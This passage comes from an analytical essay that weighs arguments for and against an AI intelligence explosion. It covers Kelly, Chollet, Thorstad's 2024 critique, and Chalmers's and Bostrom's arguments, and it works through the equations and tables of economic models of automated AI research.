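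Yudkowsky conceded that recent scientific progress looked roughly linear, but he attributed this to "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he wouldn't expect inside a single unified agent. Chollet has the better case here. Bureaucracy may well slow science, but Yudkowsky offered no evidence that it explains the whole pattern, and a shortage of easy discoveries would slow machines too.

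### Kelly's many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that minds can be ranked. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argued that if they could, we should be able to order animals as different as squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, but nobody has a scientific measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it can't do much else that we would call clever. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities with trade-offs between them, so a machine good at everything would lose to specialised ones. He expected a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind, named after the period when most major groups of animals appeared, rather than an explosion like a bomb's.

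He also asked why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence. In mathematics, at least, that is now hard to believe, since AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. His point about the variety of minds has held up better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a more recent philosophical paper, likewise rejects the idea that AI advances along a single line from narrow ability to human level and beyond. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

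An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, however. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which requires a separate comparison for each activity but no common scale. The feedback loop requires even less: a machine good enough at AI research to build another that is better at it, even if both are poor at other tasks. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn.

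Ord explains that recent economic models avoid having to measure intelligence. They assume AI that can already do research as well as a person, and track how much computing power it needs. If better software halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. Ord points out that this is an "efficiency explosion", or an explosion of labour, and not strictly one of intelligence. It would still compress years of AI research into months if the improvements kept coming fast enough.

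The many dimensions of intelligence affect what such an explosion would achieve. AI research requires a mixture of abilities, and an AI that wrote excellent code but chose experiments badly might still need people to choose the experiments. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much of their recent progress came from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they may level off on other tasks. So Kelly's objection does little to weaken the claim that AI could rapidly improve AI, but it is a good reason to doubt that the result would be equally good at medicine, politics and engineering.

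### An explosion made of many minds

A newer version of the social view accepts that intelligence can explode. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, researchers on a Google team that studies the nature of intelligence, take this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026). They call the idea of one gigantic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that human intelligence is already collective, and that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways for minds to work together. Language let each generation build on the last. Writing and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any of them lived, even though a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he helped run.

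Their evidence from AI comes from an earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out something like a debate while working on hard problems, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different points of view. The researchers found that encouraging these debates improved accuracy. When they trained models with rewards only for correct answers, the debates became more common without prompting.

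Evans and his co-authors expect future progress to come from large societies of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give them different parts of the work and combine their results. They want people to design institutions for such societies, with defined roles like those of judge and jury, and AI systems that check one another.

Evans and colleagues agree with Chollet that intelligence is social and that much of it lies outside individual brains. Chollet inferred that a better brain would change little, whereas they see social organisation as the source of every intelligence explosion so far. Part of the disagreement is about the word "explosion". When they write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", they mean a new level of collective intelligence, which may or may not arrive quickly. They give no rate of growth, and the transitions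 they describe took thousands of years.

Their argument also weakens Good's idea less than they suggest. Yudkowsky had already written that it matters little whether a system is a hundred agents or one, as long as it acts coherently. Thousands of AI agents that improve their own software could together produce an intelligence explosion. And if the useful debate takes place inside one model, a single system can have some of the advantages of a group. But the emphasis on different perspectives supports one of Lambert's doubts, because many copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

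### What Chollet thinks now

Chollet no longer seems to expect bottlenecks to stop self-improvement. In 2017 he wrote that other parts of any self-improving system would "inevitably" become bottlenecks. In January 2025 he announced Ndea, an AI laboratory he had started with Mike Knoop. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, describes its aim as "a factory for rapid scientific advancement". The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes him as seeing "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight".

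Chollet still denies that intelligence can grow without limit, and now has a more precise reason. Since 2019 he has defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He created ARC to measure this, using puzzles that people can solve after seeing a few examples. In 2025, The Decoder reported that leading models scored between 0 and 2 per cent on the second version. AI agents had largely mastered that version by March 2026, but he attributed this mainly to training on answers that a computer could check. A third version now tests how efficiently an AI explores unfamiliar games.

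In a post discussed in the blogger Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares greater intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. Chollet thinks human learning is already close to the best possible, and that people can get most of machines' other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, from tools like computers and notebooks.

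Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone think about all of them at once, as AlphaFold roughly does with the parts of a protein. He also uses the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet, arguing that human learning may be close to ideal for the problems our ancestors faced and still be poor for others. Even a strict limit on learning efficiency would not rule out an explosion of research labour, because a machine that learned only as well as a good scientist could run in thousands of copies, each much faster than a person.

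Chollet now expects human-level AI soon, possibly by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his appearance on Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). He thinks it might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. He gives his own laboratory's method a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success, and wants AI that can improve itself without waiting for human engineers. This doesn't commit him to an explosion, since a system can improve steadily without human help. But he can no longer consistently argue that self-improving AI must run into bottlenecks, because he is trying to build AI that avoids them.

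## David Thorstad, 2024: the philosophical case against explosive growth

Chollet no longer argues that bottlenecks must stop machines from improving themselves. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks bottlenecks would probably slow self-improvement. His 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, "Against the singularity hypothesis", adds four other reasons for doubt. Earlier sceptics often attacked the notion of general intelligence or denied that machines would soon match people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the notion makes sense and that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only how fast they would improve after that.

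### How fast intelligence would have to grow

Thorstad takes his definition from a 2012 anthology on the subject. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a break in human history. The quantity he considers is the general intelligence of machines. Most supporters expect the break to come from machines at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people, or as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

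Familiar kinds of growth are slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, as Bostrom did in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a curve that reaches infinity after 18 months.

Hyperbolic growth can be real and still end early. Thorstad's cautionary example is a 1960 model of world population, which Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors used to predict that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The model had fitted the past well because more people produced more food and better technology, which supported more people. It failed when richer families began to have fewer children, which broke this loop.

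### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Showing that explosive growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, would therefore not be enough.

The claim looks less improbable if it continues an old pattern of growth. A reader of *Summary*, Nicholas Kruus's short account of the paper, cited work by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. In a comment under Riley Harris's account of the paper, someone who appears to be Thorstad rejected this view, writing that the economy had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth and that the fastest it had ever sustained was exponential. Output figures for the period before about 1800 are mostly rough estimates, so they can't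 show which view is right.

The argument also supports less than Thorstad sometimes claims. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version, and the second word fits his argument better. But he also writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which doesn't follow from a lack of good evidence for it. Aaronson later admitted to a similar mistake.

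### Ideas that get harder to find

The second reason is that research usually becomes less productive. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live near the surface and bite easily, but those that remain are deeper and warier. He gives three examples:

- **Computer chips.** The eighteenfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 is an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues.
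- **Drugs.** Jack Scannell and his colleagues counted over forty newly approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, and less than one in the 2000s.
- **Farming.** Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

The drug figures are the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret, because regulators also began to require much more testing. The extra testing makes a drug more expensive to approve without making the idea for it harder to find.

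AI systems that do research might avoid one cause of the decline, which is that people need ever longer to learn what their predecessors discovered. But Thorstad argues that the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem being studied, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. This seems right, though progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

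If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year. In one column the research force stays fixed, and in the other it doubles whenever the technology does, as it might if better technology let a company run twice as many AI researchers.

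| Doubling | Research needed | Months, fixed research force | Months, research force doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 1.14 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| Third | 1.31 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 1.50 | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| Fifth | 1.71 | 20.5 | 1.3 |
| Tenth | 3.35 | 40.2 | 0.08 |

Research productivity falls at the same rate in both columns. Ten doublings take almost 20 years with a fixed research force but only 28 months with a growing one, and the last of those takes about two days. No real chip industry could move that fast, but the need to build factories would be what limits it, rather than falling productivity.

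Thorstad had written on his blog that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace must slow even when AI does all the research. A reader of *Summary* pointed out that this is wrong and that the paper avoids the mistake. Someone who appears to be Thorstad, replying from Harris's account, agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume faster growth in research to make up for them. He meant diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, which supporters would have to outweigh.

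His choice of example doesn't help his case either. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by economists in World Commerce Review, reports that returns have diminished much less in computer hardware than in other parts of the economy. Economists have had to estimate the returns for software separately.

All this assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought defend this assumption in *Rebooting the singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other recent critics. When they announced the paper online, a reader objected that AIs are identical clones, while each person a company hires brings a different background and new ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whom a machine can copy. He argued that her copies could retrain and develop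 their own ideas, while a company that hired people instead would soon run out of engineers as good as Ava.

The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots. Lambert has the same worry about AI agents. This is a good reason to count additional copies for less, but at the rate in the table, growth would stop accelerating only if doubling the number of copies added 14 per cent or less to useful research. If it added 50 per cent, each doubling of the technology would still take about a quarter less time than the one before.

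### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason comes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is another application of Amdahl's law. Thorstad adds that software may have little room for improvement if existing algorithms are already close to the best possible, and that better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

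The calculation implies a limit on how fast research can become, but the limit is high. Research at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress in a year, which most people would call an intelligence explosion. The part of the work that does not speed up would have to be considerably larger than a tenth to prevent that.

One reader of Harris's account objected that the inputs to AI development can often replace one another. A company short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that learn from less. Another reader objected that the argument is too broad, since bottlenecks did not keep machines from surpassing people at chess and Go. The first objection is better. People did the research that made machines superhuman at Go, so Go is little evidence of what would slow an AI that improves itself. Substitution directly weakens Thorstad's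 claim that one bottleneck is enough, though it has limits, because a large experiment needs computing power however well it is designed.

Thorstad suggested that algorithms may already be nearly perfect, noting that computer scientists had worked on methods such as search for a very long time. That suggestion looks much weaker now that AI has found new methods for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication. These methods may not make neural networks any more efficient, but they show that long study is poor evidence that little remains to be found.

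The fourth reason is that growth eventually meets physical limits. Thorstad's example is again Moore's law. Engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. One reader of *Summary* doubted the point about energy, because the energy a chip uses has not risen faster than the amount of computing it does. Thorstad replied that few people dispute that superintelligence would need a lot of energy.

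Both can be right, but neither remark shows how close the limit is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with far less power than a data centre uses. Physical limits rule out the infinity in Bostrom's model, as its supporters accept. They are a much weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips.

### Exponential computing, linear results

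Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He relies on Neil Thompson and his colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially, but performance had improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe.

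The pattern is real, but much of it comes from the scales. Thompson's group measured chess and Go in Elo points, the logarithmic scale that Ord discusses. If a program gains 400 points with every tenfold increase in computing power, its Elo gains look linear, but its odds of winning grow in proportion to the computing power. In weather forecasting, the slow gains instead reflect how the atmosphere behaves. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires measurements about one and a half times as precise. A far more intelligent forecaster would face the same difficulty.

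Test scores are no better, because they can't exceed 100 per cent. In a footnote, Thorstad suggests measuring intelligence with Chollet's ARC puzzles. AI went from solving almost none of the puzzles in the second version to near mastery in about a year, but that doesn't mean it became fifty times more intelligent. A percentage shows when a machine passes a particular level of difficulty, but not how much it has improved since the previous level or how much more it will improve.

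Thorstad anticipates some of this and invites his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that intelligence itself will grow a thousandfold. The economic version of the argument doesn't require intelligence to grow, because twice the computing power runs twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. The same reader of *Summary* who mentioned Roodman thought the best arguments for a singularity rest on this supply of research labour. He conceded that it would not prove that any machine was orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, but thought that orders of magnitude more intellectual work would have many of the same effects.

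### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Thorstad then asks whether the two best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion can overcome his reasons for doubt. The first comes from Chalmers, who assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design another at least 10 per cent more intelligent again. Chalmers knew the thesis might fail. If a 10 per cent gain led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21 per cent above its starting point.

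He supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad has two objections to the example. First, it comes from a single, very early moment, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is different from design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both objections succeed. One might add that Turing's computer could not design anything, so the example doesn't include even one full round of improvement.

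In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had examined the thesis, since he thought his whole argument might depend on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit, the point Walsh later illustrated with his halving steps. Chalmers replied that his argument already assumed every step would be at least a certain size. That assumption makes the argument valid, but it leaves open whether real steps would be that large.

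He also repeated a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A "superteacher" teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers thought the likely flaw was that a teacher who is 10 per cent better can't make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching, partly because human brains have limited capacity. Software has no fixed limit of that kind, but the parody shows that Good's steps can't establish an explosion without evidence about the size of the gains.

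Chalmers's fallback was that speed and numbers might be enough. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Even if this being had as many minds as the project had geniuses, it would have to think roughly 158 million times faster than a person. The example shows that great speed could matter as much as great intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that much speed.

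### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's argument starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does the designing and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, growth is only linear, and if it falls as 1/*I*, growth is hyperbolic.

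Bostrom's 18 months come from the last case. He starts the clock when the AI contributes as much effort as people do, and assumes that people alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. If intelligence starts at 1 and *t* is the number of months, it grows as

*I* = 2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18)).

This gives 2 after 7.5 months and 1,000 just before month 18, when the lower half of the fraction reaches zero.

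Thorstad argues that Bostrom gives weak reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are plausible but modest. Engineers could quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain, feed an AI more data or give it faster hardware. The other two, a single brilliant insight into software and a sudden shift to general reasoning, mostly restate the hope that an explosion will happen. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a sympathetic reader had reached a similar verdict. He thought that extra data and hardware would give one-off gains, which developers had probably used up already, so the case had to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. Thorstad says less about that increase, although Good's feedback loop would provide it.

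He was right that absorbing the Library of Congress would not make an AI superintelligent overnight. But training on enormous amounts of text did produce systems with broad abilities, which was a larger step than his dismissal suggested.

Bostrom's remaining evidence was historical. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance had fallen as 1/*I*. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, since a doubling required eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad is right, and this removes Bostrom's support for the exact 1/*I* curve.

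Thorstad then goes too far in concluding that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's equation would not yield even exponential growth. Bloom's figure is the effort needed for a doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 160,000. That fall is somewhat smaller than Bostrom assumed, but it is still enough for hyperbolic growth in his equation if intelligence rises in proportion to transistor counts. Thorstad denies that it does, so his case against Bostrom depends on his fifth reason, and therefore on the choice of scale.

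### How much growth would be enough

Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may be no great threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. He thinks it matters when AI has to improve by many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline compounds over many rounds. But the research force also grows with each round. Suppose each doubling takes 50 per cent more effort than the last, a far steeper rise than in chips. The tenth doubling then takes 38 times as much effort as the first, but a research force that has doubled nine times is 512 times larger. If each doubling takes three times as much effort as the last, the tenth takes almost 20,000 times as much as the first, and progress becomes very slow. The paper therefore doesn't rule out growth of two or three orders of magnitude. Whether such growth is possible depends on how quickly the required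 effort rises, which Thorstad doesn't estimate for AI.

Readers also asked why growth had to last so long. Under *Summary*, one thought that a few days of explosive growth could be enough. Thorstad answered that short bursts produce something like the rise in population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the edge of a black hole. The reader replied that the break in history would come when people were no longer the most intelligent beings or in control of their own future. The reader's test is better for judging whether AI is dangerous, because a machine only somewhat more capable than its makers might already be out of their control if it improved too fast for them to check it.

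*Rebooting the singularity* builds on that thought. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer evidence that the strong version is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, takes a similar position. It grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

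Thorstad rejected this move in October 2025, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said the weak version drops both the accelerating growth and the machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He called it an entirely different claim and accused its supporters of using the word "weak" to back away from their original one. He has a point about the history, since Good, Vinge and Bostrom all predicted something much more dramatic. But Chalmers's premises required only that each stage follow the last within decades, not that the rate accelerate. The weaker claim may also be true even if supporters have retreated to it.

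In the interview, Thorstad also explains why he cares about the answer. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more to AI safety, partly because of arguments like Bostrom's. Thorstad would rather they spent it on poverty and disease, and he is extending his case in a book called *Beyond Longtermism*. He found *AI 2027* disheartening because he thought it had spread widely as a story without research good enough to establish its conclusions.

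He acknowledged in the same conversation that researchers at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy had worked on mathematical models that support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad points out in his paper that even such models often assume falling research productivity. Growth still becomes explosive in some models that make this assumption.

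## Economic models, 2025 and 2026: can automated research outrun diminishing returns?

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson gave the first full argument that a software intelligence explosion could happen even if each discovery is harder than the last. They expected research to speed up immediately once AI could do every part of AI research, because a company needs much more compute to train an AI system than to run one copy of it. The chips that trained a leading system in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues later estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of roughly 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They based this on the chips generating about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on a test in which AI systems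 used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's systems. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, as Eth and Davidson warned it might, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Progress can jump in speed without continuing to accelerate. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, progress keeps speeding up only as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

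### The growth equation

Economists describe this race between a growing workforce and harder discoveries with an equation based on a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

*A* is the quality of AI software. If new software needs half as much compute to do the same thing, *A* has doubled. *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.

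The exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes a fixed team 2^β times as long as the last.

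Full automation links *E* to *A*, because halving the compute that each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same chips. The link is less certain if the software makes training more efficient instead. The company then gets better AI researchers rather than more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling *A* still has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

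Suppose that *A* has just doubled. With the old workforce, the next doubling would take 2^β times as long as the last. But the workforce has doubled too, so it works 2^λ times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the ratio

r = λ/β

is above 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. It is also the number of times software quality doubles when total research input doubles once, and this makes it possible to estimate r from the past.

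### Two values of r

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. A fixed workforce would then need 2.01 times as long for each doubling as for the one before, but the workforce also doubles, which makes it 2.64 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

They set the length of the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The table compares their result with a case where r = 0.8, which keeps β at 1.01 and lowers λ to 0.81. In that case, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

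| Doubling | Software quality afterwards | Months needed, r = 1.39 | Months needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 4 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 8 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 32 | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Seventh | 128 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Ninth | 512 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| All nine | 512 | 17 | 76 |

If r is 1.39, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months than at the start. Two months later, the equation gives an infinite rate of progress. Physical limits make that impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Eth and Davidson saw no good reason to think that these limits are only just above the abilities of the first AI that can do all AI research, because humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible.

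With r = 0.8, the same improvement takes more than six years, and by the end progress is less than a third as fast as it was at the start. But this column starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed that Eth and Davidson expected when millions of AI researchers join in. They guessed that the first doubling might then take a month or two. If it takes one month, all nine doublings at r = 0.8 take about 17 months, the same as in the other column. So even if r is below 1 and progress can't accelerate forever, several years of progress could still happen in one year.

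A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, progress becomes ten times faster in about 23 months instead of 17, so the result is not very sensitive to λ as long as r is right.

### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

The averages come from estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI. They needed to know how fast software had improved and how much research had gone into improving it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in this model, comparing the growth rates of software quality and research effort is enough to tell whether a loop would explode. If software quality doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r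 is 2.

Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. They had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they assumed steady progress. They then used Bayesian statistics to estimate r. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with a 90 per cent chance that r lay between 0.73 and 2.09. For language models it was 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The range for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards, was 0.38 to 2.71. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning therefore allow for either a fizzle or an explosion.

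Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because language model researchers borrow ideas from fields such as computer vision, and a count of papers in one field misses the contribution of work in another. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated effort at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute 3.7-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. If compute counts as two thirds of the research input, as its share of the budget suggests, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. This gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. But this estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

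The growth of compute causes a more serious problem for the estimates based on papers. Some improvements work much better at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. An economist who credits researchers with the whole improvement includes gains that depended on new chips, so the estimate of r is too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. The analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

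Holding the number of chips fixed wouldn't undo those gains, but it might make new ones harder to find, because each increase in scale gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries. Eth and Davidson raised this objection to their own argument. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4, which included an allowance for improvements that training efficiency doesn't measure, such as better use of a model after training. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Both ranges are judgements rather than measurements.

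Ho and Whitfill also doubted that the equation still works at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress at once. But even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

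### Experiments need compute

How much a fixed number of chips would hold AI researchers back depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits progress. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

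A standard formula for the total research effort *F*, from research compute *K* and labour *L*, is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number γ sets the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). In the table, compute and labour have equal weight, compute stays at 1, and only the number of researchers increases.

| Researchers | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
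|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort, however many are added. Progress gets a single boost and then slows as ideas become harder to find. With σ = 2, ten thousand researchers produce thousands of times as much research effort as one, and whether progress explodes depends again on r.

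Even the middle case, where σ is 1, counts against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of the research input, which they put at about a third. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates fall below 1 as well.

But a value of σ only slightly below 1 still allows a very large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83. Software progress could then be at most about 30 times faster than today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take less than two weeks.

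Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of compute. Better software reduces the compute each test needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and analyse every result in depth. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

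The argument that better software lets a company run more experiments, because each needs less computing power, has a gap. If the same software lets the company build a more powerful system with the same chips, the experiments may have to become more powerful as well. In that case, making training ten times more efficient for both the experiments and the new system doesn't change how many experiments the company can run for each new system. Small experiments would avoid this problem only if their results still hold for the most powerful systems.

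### Four companies and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company uses more of an input when it becomes cheaper relative to another, and that the size of the increase shows how easily the company can substitute one input for the other.

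They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting suitable chips, adjusted for the chips' speed. They then compared changes in the relative price of labour and compute with changes in research compute per employee.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. If they had been unable to replace people with compute, that share would have fallen. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range that would allow an intelligence explosion.

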